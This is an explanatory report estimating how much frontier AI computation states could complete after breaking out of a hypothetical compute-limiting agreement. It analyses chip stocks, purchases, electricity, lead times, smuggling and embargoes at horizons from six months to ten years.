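# How the time horizon changes which input limits a state's AI breakout capacity

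## What is breakout capacity, and why does it depend on a time horizon?

Breakout capacity is how much frontier AI development (work on the most capable systems of the day) a state could complete within a stated time after deciding to break out of an agreement that limits such development. Breaking out means departing from the agreement to build a system it forbids. A state can do this openly, by announcing its withdrawal, or secretly, while still claiming to comply. Breakout time is the time from the decision until the forbidden system exists. These terms come from nuclear arms control, where negotiators wanted to know whether other governments would have time to notice a violation and respond. No international agreement yet caps frontier AI, so estimates of breakout capacity concern possible future agreements.

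The horizon is the stated time in the definition. A figure for a country's AI strength means little without a horizon, because the hardware the country runs today and the hardware it has announced can differ by a factor of a hundred.

### A ranking without a horizon

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by the Texas data-centre company TRG Datacenters, shows what happens when the time horizon is missing. It puts the United States first, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million H100-equivalents (H100e), Saudi Arabia third with 7.2 million, and China seventh with 400,000. One H100e is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the ranking as news in *UAE and Saudi Arabia among world's top three AI superpowers, analysis finds* (Combs, 2025).

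The Emirati figure cannot describe installed hardware. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimated the whole world's cumulative capacity at more than 15 million H100e in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, while TRG's figures for ten countries add up to about 79 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates Epoch's estimate to 8 January 2026.

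TRG's numbers are also inconsistent with each other. The company credits the Emirates with 188,000 chips, which implies more than 120 H100e per chip. Nvidia's B200, a leading chip of the time, is worth a little over two H100e, according to the specifications collected in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). TRG also gives the Emirates 6,400 megawatts, or about 277 watts per H100e for everything, including servers and cooling. No hardware on sale in 2025 was that efficient, and a B200 draws roughly 440 watts per H100e before servers and cooling are counted.

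The most likely explanation is that TRG counted planned sites as if they were running. It took its data from Epoch AI's list of GPU clusters (large groups of AI chips at one site), and Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) says that the list includes planned clusters and labels them as planned. When Epoch AI knows only a future site's power supply, it sometimes estimates performance from that, and for sites several years off it assumes that chips will keep getting 1.26 times more efficient each year. Including these estimates would explain why TRG's table shows enormous computing power but few identified chips and too little electricity to run it. TRG's article does not state which entries it kept, so this is an inference, though a strong one. Epoch AI's standard analysis includes only clusters that exist or once existed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the paper behind the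 same dataset, attributes about 75% of recorded performance to the United States and 15% to China, which ranks second.

Most of the Emirati total probably comes from a single project, a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi whose plans the US and Emirati presidents unveiled in May 2025. In October 2025, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* described the first gigawatt as under construction, with 200 megawatts due to open in 2026. Gulf News' *New update on Stargate UAE* adds that the developer had no confirmed completion dates beyond those 200 megawatts. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an analyst's estimate that they would power about 100,000 Nvidia chips, which would equal around 250,000 H100e, or 1% of TRG's number. According to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the 200 megawatts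 were still not running a year after ground-breaking.

By contrast, the table understates China's compute. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* states that the dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity, and its coverage of Chinese companies is especially thin. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's share at about an eighth of the world total, including what Chinese firms rent through the cloud. That total had by then reached 20 million H100e, which puts China at around 2.5 million. A table of this kind therefore can't rank states by breakout capacity at any horizon, because it compares what one country hopes to have in the 2030s with a fraction of what another has now.

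### Stock and flow in the Iran nuclear deal

Nuclear inspectors have an exact definition of breakout time. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes it as the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon, which analysts estimate from the state's uranium stockpile and enrichment plants. The stockpile is a stock, the amount the state has on the first day, and the plants supply a flow, the amount it adds per month or year afterwards.

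The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, capped both Iran's uranium stockpile and its enrichment capacity. For fifteen years, Iran could hold no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, enriched to at most 3.67%. For ten years, it could enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all of its oldest model. The US government estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and a year or more under it.

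A rough calculation also gives about one year. Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units. Making one weapon's worth of 90% enriched uranium (25 kg of the isotope uranium-235, by the international inspectors' convention) takes about 5,300 units starting from natural uranium. Enriching the permitted 300 kg has already taken about 900 of those units, which leaves 4,400. At about 0.9 units a year each, 5,060 of the old centrifuges provide about 4,500 a year.

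Loosening either cap shortens the time. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded both limits. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that the time had fallen to about twelve days. Much of the drop came from the stock, because Iran by then held uranium that had already undergone most of the enrichment needed for a weapon.

Iran had also put its surplus centrifuges into monitored storage in 2016 instead of destroying them. It could have reinstalled them during a breakout, but that would have taken time. The delay between deciding to add an input and being able to use it is called the input's lead time. An input whose lead time is longer than the horizon adds nothing to breakout capacity.

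### Where the comparison fails

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse call computing power the part of AI development most analogous to uranium, but they list reasons for caution. The most serious one for any calculation is that AI has no equivalent of the known mass of uranium that a weapon needs. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous system needs, the relation between computation and ability is poorly understood, and new abilities can arrive unexpectedly. An AI breakout time therefore has no definite value until somebody sets a threshold, such as a maximum size for a training run. Breakout capacity avoids this problem because it measures how much a state could do by a given date and leaves open whether that is enough. Once an agreement sets a threshold, the breakout time is the date on which capacity crosses it. Several proposals would set a target for that time, much as the Iran deal did.

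AI chips are also already widespread. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and most do ordinary commercial work. Iran, by comparison, enriched uranium at two known sites. An inspector can test uranium to see whether it has been enriched, but a computation leaves no physical trace in the chip, so an inspector walking through a data centre could hardly distinguish a permitted use from a forbidden one.

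A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it produces computation hour after hour instead of being used up. A chip factory is then like a plant that makes centrifuges. The Iran calculation held the number of centrifuges constant for a year. An AI calculation over several years can't hold the number of chips constant, because the state may keep adding them, and each one keeps working until the horizon ends.

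### What an H100-equivalent measures

The machines are accelerators, chips built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. Their output is counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication, and developers give the size of a training run as its total FLOP. That total is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's rated speed, the share of that speed the software achieves, and the running time. A hundred thousand H100s running for six months at 40% of their rated 16-bit speed would perform about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

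Adding up different accelerators requires a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 scores about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI calls this an imperfect proxy, based on specifications on paper. It also counts chips that have been delivered and are ready for installation, some of which are not yet running. The gap between delivered and running chips could matter at a six-month horizon but hardly matters at ten years.

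A chip's peak speed overstates its actual performance when its other parts can't keep up. A processor has to wait for data from memory, which is why leading accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside the processor. In a large training run, it also waits for results from thousands of other chips, so the network between them also limits its speed. Huawei's newest chip network reaches less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, according to Blablová and Rahman. Huawei's programming software is twelve years younger than Nvidia's, and developers complain of crashes and poor documentation.

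The best-known test of how much the H100-equivalent (H100e) unit overstates Chinese chips is less clear than usually reported. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed, and *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts each 910C as roughly 0.77 H100e. Tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek put the chip at about 60% of an H100's performance. If that means 60% of what an H100 achieves in practice, the unit overstates the 910C by more than a quarter. Blablová and Rahman instead apply the 60% to the H100's rated speed, and an H100 itself reaches only 70–75% of that rating in practice. If they are right, the 910C loses less of its paper speed than the H100 does, and the unit doesn't overstate it in this test. The first reading seems more natural, but a discount for Chinese chips shouldn't rest on this number alone.

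Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives better evidence that the H100e misses something. It reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The index of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips. An H100e of old hardware is therefore worth less for running agents than an H100e of new hardware.

The software part of the discount should also shrink as the horizon lengthens. A state with six months must run its existing programs on the chips it has, and moving a training program to unfamiliar hardware could take much of that time. Over five years, its engineers can rewrite the programs.

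### Four horizons and two trade cases

Two imaginary states show why the ranking of countries can change with the time horizon. The first has a million H100e and can add none. The second has 300,000 and steadily adds 400,000 a year from the start of its second year. The table shows how much computation each could complete if no chips wear out, in millions of H100e-years (one H100e running for one year).

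| Horizon | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Two years | 2 | 0.8 |
| Five years | 5 | 4.7 |
| Ten years | 10 | 19.2 |

The state with the larger stock leads for five years, and then the state with the flow passes it. Real states differ in many more inputs than these, but the four horizons are far enough apart to show such a reversal. Six months is shorter than most lead times. Two years can be enough to finish a data centre already under construction, while five and ten years are long enough to build factories and power plants and train new researchers.

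At each time horizon, one input usually limits breakout capacity more than the others. Specialists say that this input "binds", meaning that a little more of it would raise breakout capacity more than a little more of any other input. According to Epoch AI, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was perhaps the tightest constraint on chip production in late 2025. Extra processors would have added few finished accelerators without the memory to go with them.

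Which input limits breakout capacity also depends on whether foreign suppliers keep selling to the state. In the open trade case, a state breaking out can still buy foreign chips, chipmaking tools and memory. In the embargo case, foreign supply stops on the day the breakout becomes known.

An open breakout makes an embargo likely, because suppliers' governments learn of it at once and there are few suppliers. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading accelerators, three companies make most of the HBM, and the Dutch firm ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. The United States and several allies already restrict sales of such goods to China. An embargo is less likely if the United States breaks out, since Taiwan and South Korea would have to cut off the country they rely on for defence. A state planning an open exit also has a strong incentive to stockpile supplies before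 announcing it.

While a breakout is secret, sellers have no reason to stop supplying the state. It can keep ordering accelerators for permitted work and divert some of them, and it remains in the open trade case until somebody finds out. Secrecy limits the project's scale, because a very large order or an unexplained power line could reveal it.

Neither case will hold exactly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, despite the export controls, with a median equal to about a third of the country's computing power. A real embargo would probably leak too. It could also immediately cut off some of the computing power a state already uses, since a foreign cloud company can close a rented account within hours. Chips already in the country would keep running, so the embargo would mainly limit the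 supply of new ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory.

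## How does the limiting input change as the horizon lengthens?

A chip that arrives halfway through a breakout can do only half as much work by the end as one that was there from the first day. The calculation in this section follows from that, beginning with chips alone and then adding electricity, lead times, wear and better algorithms.

### A steady flow of new chips

Suppose a state has *S* H100e installed and immediately starts adding chips at a constant rate of *a* H100e per year. The new chips match the old ones in capacity after *S*/*a* years. For a state that starts with 1 million H100e and adds 500,000 per year, that takes two years.

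New chips take longer to match the old ones in completed computation than in number. The old chips run for the whole period and complete St H100e-years. The new ones arrive evenly over the period, so they run for half of it on average and complete at × t/2, or at²/2. The two totals are equal when t = 2S/a, which is four years for the same state. In its third and fourth years, most of this state's chips are new, but the old ones have still done most of the work completed since the decision.

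A delay before the first new chips arrive makes the gap wider. If the lead time is L years, the capacity crossover moves back by exactly L. The crossover in accumulated computation moves back further, because the old chips keep working while the state waits. Solving a(t − L)²/2 = St gives

t = L + S/a + √((S/a)² + 2LS/a).

With a lead time of one year, the state in the example needs 5.8 years instead of four.

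Accumulated computation is the better measure of breakout capacity, because experiments and failed attempts also use computation. Computing capacity on a given date matters more for a single large training run late in the period, which can use only the chips that exist while it runs.

### When the additions grow too

The flow of new chips has not been constant in recent years. If total capacity doubles every d months, new chips match the old ones after d months, by definition. For accumulated computation, add up the capacity over time. After t months the total is S × (d/ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1). The new chips have done as much as the old ones when this total is twice St, and the equation then reduces to

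2^(t/d) − 1 = 2 ln 2 × (t/d).

The solution, t ≈ 1.81d, does not depend on the state's starting stock S. New chips match the old in accumulated computation after about 16 months if the doubling time d is nine months, and after just under 13 months if it is seven.

In October 2026, Epoch AI published the latest worldwide estimate, which is that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. This rate is easy to mistake for growth in total computing power, or even in the number of chips. The New York Times wrote in July 2026, in a passage quoted in the newsletter *Weekly*, that the world's roughly 20 million AI chips should double about every nine months. Computing power grows faster than the number of chips because the chips also improve. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the number of chips in leading AI supercomputers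 and the performance of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Together, these increases also double computing power about every nine months, but adding chips alone would take nearly 18 months to double it.

A stock grows at the same rate as its additions once the additions have grown steadily for long enough. With a nine-month doubling time, the stock then equals about 13 months of sales at the current pace. The world's stock of AI chips is close to this point. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 and estimates that the stock tripled that year, while additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. The stock grew faster than its additions because few chips dated from before the 2023 boom. If additions now grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock would grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027. After that,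 a nine-month doubling time would describe both reasonably well.

Epoch AI's earlier estimate, from January 2026, was faster, at 3.3-fold growth a year, or a doubling every seven months (90% confidence interval six to eight months). Both estimates were fitted to quarterly sales rather than the stock, and they differ mainly in the years they cover. The January fit starts in 2022 and includes 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold as Nvidia's H100 came into use, while the October fit starts in 2024. The slowdown is already visible in the January data, where total listed sales rose 2.9-fold, from about 1.4 million H100e in the third quarter of 2024 to 3.9 million a year later.

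Nine months is therefore the better guide to current growth, though it could lengthen. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth also varies a lot from quarter to quarter. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of the Google TPUs shipped by Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

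Whether the doubling time is seven or nine months hardly matters over a six-month horizon. Over five years, a nine-month doubling time gives about a 100-fold increase, while a seven-month doubling time gives a 380-fold increase. Neither rate should be applied to a single state without checking where its chips come from, because an embargo could suddenly end an importer's growth.

### Chips need electricity, and both need time

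A state's usable capacity on any date is the number of chips it holds or the number its electricity supply can run, whichever is smaller. Increasing only the larger number adds no capacity.

Comparing the two requires a conversion between watts and H100e. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 1,100 watts per H100e. The same conversion gives about 1,500 watts for 2024 and 2,000 for 2023. A fixed supply of electricity can therefore support more computing power as newer chips replace old ones, provided the state can get them.

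This also limits exponential growth. Doubling every nine months for ten years would multiply the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 by about 10,000. Even if the power needed per H100e fell tenfold over the decade, running them all would take several times the electricity the world now generates. The money would probably run out sooner. Epoch AI expects annual spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion in 2026, nearly 1% of world output. The large cloud companies have been raising their spending by about 70% a year, which can't continue for a decade either. Over ten years, it is safer to assume that the rate of addition levels off than that the doubling time stays constant.

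Every input has a lead time. Even delivered chips have to be installed. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing power, said in May 2025 that this took about three months, though by the end of the year it had come down to weeks. When the stock is growing fast, a delay like this means that a large share of the chips sold are not yet running. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips take one quarter to enter service, and about 12 million if they take two. Power plants and chip factories take far longer to bring into service.

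### One state at four horizons

To illustrate the combined effect, an invented state starts with 1 million H100e installed and enough electricity for 5 million (about 5.6 gigawatts at OpenAI's 2025 ratio). Under open trade, it buys 2 million H100e a year, which begin to enter service after six months. It also orders new power plants on the first day. After four years, these start adding enough electricity each year for another 4 million H100e.

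The table shows how much computation an extra 1% of each input would add. The limiting input is the one with the largest gain. Chips are in millions of H100e, computation is in millions of H100e-years, and the three gains are in thousands of H100e-years.

| Horizon | Chips held | Chips it can power | Computation completed | Gain from 1% more installed chips | Gain from 1% more purchases | Gain from 1% more electricity | Limiting input |
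|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | Installed chips |
| Two years | 4 | 5 | 4.25 | 20 | 22.5 | 0 | Chip purchases |
| Five years | 10 | 9 | 21 | 25 | 40 | 145 | Electricity |
| Ten years | 20 | 29 | 95.8 | 70 | 693 | 195 | Chip purchases |

At six months, only the installed chips matter. By two years, purchases matter slightly more, even though three quarters of the chips are new by then. The lead-time formula puts the crossover at 1.9 years. After two and a half years, the state has more chips than it can power, so buying more would add nothing until the new power plants catch up three years later, when chips become the limit again. An input can therefore stop being the limit and later become it again, and states need not all follow the same sequence. A state with little spare electricity at the start might reach the power limit within months.

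An embargo on the first day changes the result almost completely. Suppose the state starts with no chip factories but can build some that produce 1 million H100e a year from the end of year five. It completes 0.5 million H100e-years in six months, the same as under open trade, but only 2 million in two years and 5 million in five. Installed chips are the limiting input at all three horizons, and most of the electricity goes unused. By ten years the total is 22.5 million, less than a quarter of the open-trade figure. The new factories have only just become the limiting input by then, because their chips take 9.3 years to match the original stock in accumulated computation.

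Secrecy would help this state a great deal. If other countries discovered the breakout and imposed the embargo only after a year, the state would already have 2 million H100e in service instead of 1 million. It would keep that advantage until its own factories opened.

### How long chips last

These totals assume that chips never fail, but there is little evidence on how long they actually last. In a study of Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI cites estimates ranging from three to more than nine years. The low estimate comes from a six-year record of 18,688 Nvidia Titan GPUs, which had a mean time between failures of 2.9 years per chip. The high estimate comes from Meta's training of Llama 3.1, during which 16,384 H100s had 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days, or one failure per chip every nine years.

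Many such failures don't destroy the chip, so Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on chip life. But the Llama record could also overstate chip life, because it covers less than two months, which is too short to detect wear that sets in after several years. Epoch AI's model assumes an average life of five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, which seems a fair central guess.

The assumed average lifespan of chips makes little difference to estimates of the world's total computing power. When Epoch AI changed it to three or nine years, the estimated growth of Nvidia's installed computing power stayed at 2.3-fold a year. If a stock doubles every nine months, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of it, so retiring them barely changes the total.

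An embargoed state doesn't have this cushion. If the installed chips are new on the first day and fail as Epoch AI assumes, half of the invented state's 1 million H100e would have failed by the end of year five and nearly all by year ten. Because most of the failures come late, its five-year total would fall only from 5 million to 4.4 million H100e-years, but its ten-year total would fall from 22.5 million to about 17 million. The new factories' cumulative compute would also overtake the original stock's after roughly 8.2 years, about a year earlier than if no chips failed.

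Wear also limits the stock of chips under open trade once purchases stop growing. The stock then can't exceed the yearly addition multiplied by the average chip life. With 2 million H100e added a year and a five-year life, that ceiling is 10 million H100e, half the table's figure for year ten.

Chips can also become obsolete while they still work. In Epoch AI's data, an Nvidia A100, which predates the H100, draws 400 watts for about 0.32 H100e, while Google's TPUv7 draws 960 watts for 2.3 H100e. The newer chip provides about three times as much computing power per watt. When electricity is the limiting input, it makes sense to scrap working A100s and give their power to TPUs. A state under embargo with electricity to spare would instead run its old chips until they broke.

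### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation. The calculation so far has not accounted for these gains, and estimates of how fast they happen differ widely.

The usual reference point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14 months), nearly a threefold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, used results from many tests to place models on a common scale of ability. Its estimates of algorithmic progress were higher than those of the earlier study but broadly consistent with them.

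Aaron Scher of the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, reached a much higher estimate the same month. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate the yearly fall in the minimum computation needed to match an existing level of ability. The median across ability levels was about 16-fold a year, and a weighted average that reflected his own judgement of the data was about 60-fold.

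The estimates differ partly because the 2024 study measured pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, while Scher included the later training stages, where much of the recent progress has taken place. His method also depends on the few most efficient models at each level, so one wrong estimate of a model's training computation can shift the result a lot. Developers can also train a small model on the output of a larger one, and the larger model's computation then doesn't appear in the small model's total. A state without access to a suitable larger model might not be able to repeat such a gain. Threefold looks like a cautious value for recent years, and 60-fold is too uncertain to plan around, but a true rate well above threefold is quite possible.

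Suppose that a forbidden system needs 4 million H100e-years with the algorithms available on the first day. That is about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if the chips achieve 40% of their rated 16-bit speed. The invented state can use better algorithms if it delays training, but it loses time by waiting. If its stock of chips is constant and algorithms improve r-fold each year, the run that finishes earliest lasts 1/ln r years, or 11 months for a threefold improvement. The table shows the shortest breakout time in each trade case, assuming that a run keeps the algorithms it started with.

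| Yearly reduction in computation needed | Open trade | Embargo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 months | 48 months |
| 3-fold | 18 months | 27 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 10 months | 11 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the breakout time with or without the embargo, and it removes most of the difference between the two cases. Without algorithmic progress, the embargo delays the system by 25 months. With a 16-fold yearly improvement, the delay is less than three months, because the state finishes before it would have received many foreign chips anyway. At that rate, installed chips provide more of the computation than purchased ones even under open trade, while purchased chips provide more when the yearly improvement is threefold.

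The state would need to get these improvements from published research or its own staff. An agreement that restricts research could slow them down, and AI systems that do research could speed them up. If progress is fast, a breakout that appears to need several years based on hardware alone could finish in about one year, while the chips already installed are still the limiting input.

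## What limits a state in the first year?

The accelerators already installed largely determine what a state can do in its first months, but no country publishes an inventory of them. Researchers estimate the stocks from customs records, company accounts and satellite images, and their estimates differ partly because they count different things.

### How many accelerators each state has

Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports explorer, launched in October 2026, combines customs records with estimates of domestic production. It puts 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022 to 2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the explorer's yearly figures.

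Judging by the yearly shares, about 14 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were in the United States. If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world total reached roughly 45 million by November 2026, with about 33 million in the United States and 4.5 million in China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* uses its own model and estimates a similar 4.8 million H100e inside China, plus about 1.2 million that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is a fifth of China's supply. The two estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk takes some of its data from Epoch AI.

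Epoch AI's summary of the explorer gives a combined share of about 18% for everywhere outside the United States and China, with no separate figures for Europe or the Gulf. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, the quantitative part of a scenario about European AI policy, assumes roughly 5% for Europe. The data centres it lists add up to about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026, or 3% of the 66 gigawatts the world would have if capacity grew 2.2-fold a year, the rate the forecast reports. But the list leaves out sites below 10 megawatts and probably misses some larger ones.

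Most public figures for the Gulf are for planned projects. Besides the Abu Dhabi campus, The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) mentions an 84-megawatt project by Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company that is aiming for more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The roughly 250,000 H100e expected in the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would be half a percent of the world's stock. The Gulf's installed share is probably below 1%, but this is a guess based on a few projects.

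The table shows how many chips are in each place, in millions of H100e. China's 2025 figure includes about 1.2 million bought legally or made at home, plus a central estimate of 0.66 million smuggled.

| Location | End of 2025 | November 2026 | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 33 | Extrapolation since mid-2026 |
| China | 1.9 | 4.5–4.8 | Smuggled chips |
| Europe | About 1 | 1.4–2.3 | Share partly assumed |
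| Gulf | Below 0.2 | Below 0.5 | Guess from known projects |
| World | 20 | 45 | Counts chips sold, including some not yet running |

### Why China's share ranges from 5% to 18%

For a breakout, a chip's location matters most, because a government can seize chips on its own soil but can't easily keep using those abroad. Many published estimates of countries' shares of computing power are based on ownership instead. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Adding Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggled chips brings China to about 9%, close to the figure from customs records. ChinaTalk's April 2026 count also included chips rented abroad and reached 2.8 million H100e, or 14%.

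Ownership and location differ for the United States too. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is slightly more than the share located in the United States, so American companies must own a substantial number of chips abroad. In a crisis, host governments could seize those chips or cut off their electricity.

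Epoch AI's survey of known clusters puts China's share at 15%, higher than the customs-based figure, even though the survey covers China especially poorly. The Federal Reserve (2026) used the same survey data and treats its Chinese numbers as lower bounds. But the survey also misses most American chips, so China's share can be too high even when its total is far too low. The survey is more useful for a rough picture of Europe. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* notes that Germany and France, traditional leaders in scientific supercomputing, now play only marginal roles in AI clusters.

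A state's share of AI capacity also depends on the unit of measurement. China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but less than 10% of their computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. They also use more electricity for the same work. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5% of world capacity in gigawatts and about 5% in H100 equivalents.

### How many chips smugglers brought to China

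Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought a median of 660,000 H100e into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI reached this range by estimating the same flow twice, once where chips leave the legal supply chain and once where dealers sell them in China.

The first estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 280,000 H100e were diverted in 2024 and 2025. Two cases account for nearly 90% of this, one involving employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduced the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion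 and corporate fraud. The result was 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers by sales per dealer. For 2024, it assumes that there were 38 to 150 dealers and that most sold between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and it adds an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. The result is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

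Epoch AI then averaged the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. The lower end of the combined range is higher than the lower end of either estimate, because averaging lets their errors partly cancel. This is justified only if the errors are unrelated, and they may not be, because several cases appear in both sets of evidence and both methods depend on what journalists and prosecutors found. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published range.

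Trade records provide a partial check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian customs data for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per H100e in the Supermicro case, the $3 billion gap would buy about 170,000 H100e. The gap may include chips that Epoch AI had already counted, but it makes a total far below 290,000 harder to believe. ChinaTalk estimates 452,000. Much of the difference from Epoch AI's estimate comes from Epoch AI's assumption that smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's newer and faster B200s.

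China had about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025 under the lowest smuggling estimate and 2.8 million under the highest. Running all of them for six months would yield between 0.75 and 1.4 million H100e-years, while the 14 million H100e in the United States would yield 7 million. The highest estimate gives China nearly twice the capacity of the lowest, but still only a fifth of the American total.

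Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of chips bought legally. One dealer told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, which is far too few for a large training run unless a buyer combines many orders. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled machines, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

### Chips that an embargo would remove

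After an embargo, China would keep the chips it had smuggled in but lose access to those it rents abroad. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that data centres abroad would provide about 24% of China's computing power by the end of 2026. That share is close to ChinaTalk's figure of a fifth. Three quarters of the data centres in the Institute's estimate are in Southeast Asia.

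The loss would be larger for training the most advanced models. ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips as suitable for this, and a third of the chips in those clusters are rented. Its figures imply that China could use about 3.6 million H100e in such clusters before an embargo and 2.4 million afterwards. ChinaTalk's April article argued that communication delays with overseas sites made rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. The November article counts them as suitable, which seems right, since the heaviest traffic in a training run passes between chips at the same site. It also cites an analysis by Will DePue, a former OpenAI employee, who found signs that Chinese labs had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Chinese companies can only rent or smuggle.

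Foreign governments could cut off this supply quickly because it is concentrated in a few places. Three sites in Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, hold about 94% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at overseas sites linked to Chinese tenants. China might lose part of this supply even without a breakout. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100e. Existing providers have ninety days to get a licence, but ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the rule strictly.

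### Ninety days at Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI puts this at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest AI data centre in the world, which therefore has around 1.16 million H100e.

An H100 can perform 9.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second on paper, and 90 days contain 7.8 million seconds. If Horinger achieves 40% of its rated speed, it completes

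81,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. That was the largest published estimate for any model at the time. Developers have probably done larger training runs since, but they disclose little about them.

| Site | Share of rated speed achieved | FLOP in 90 days | Multiple of Grok 4 |
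|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 25% | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 |
| Horinger | 40% | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| Colossus 2 | 40% | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 7 |

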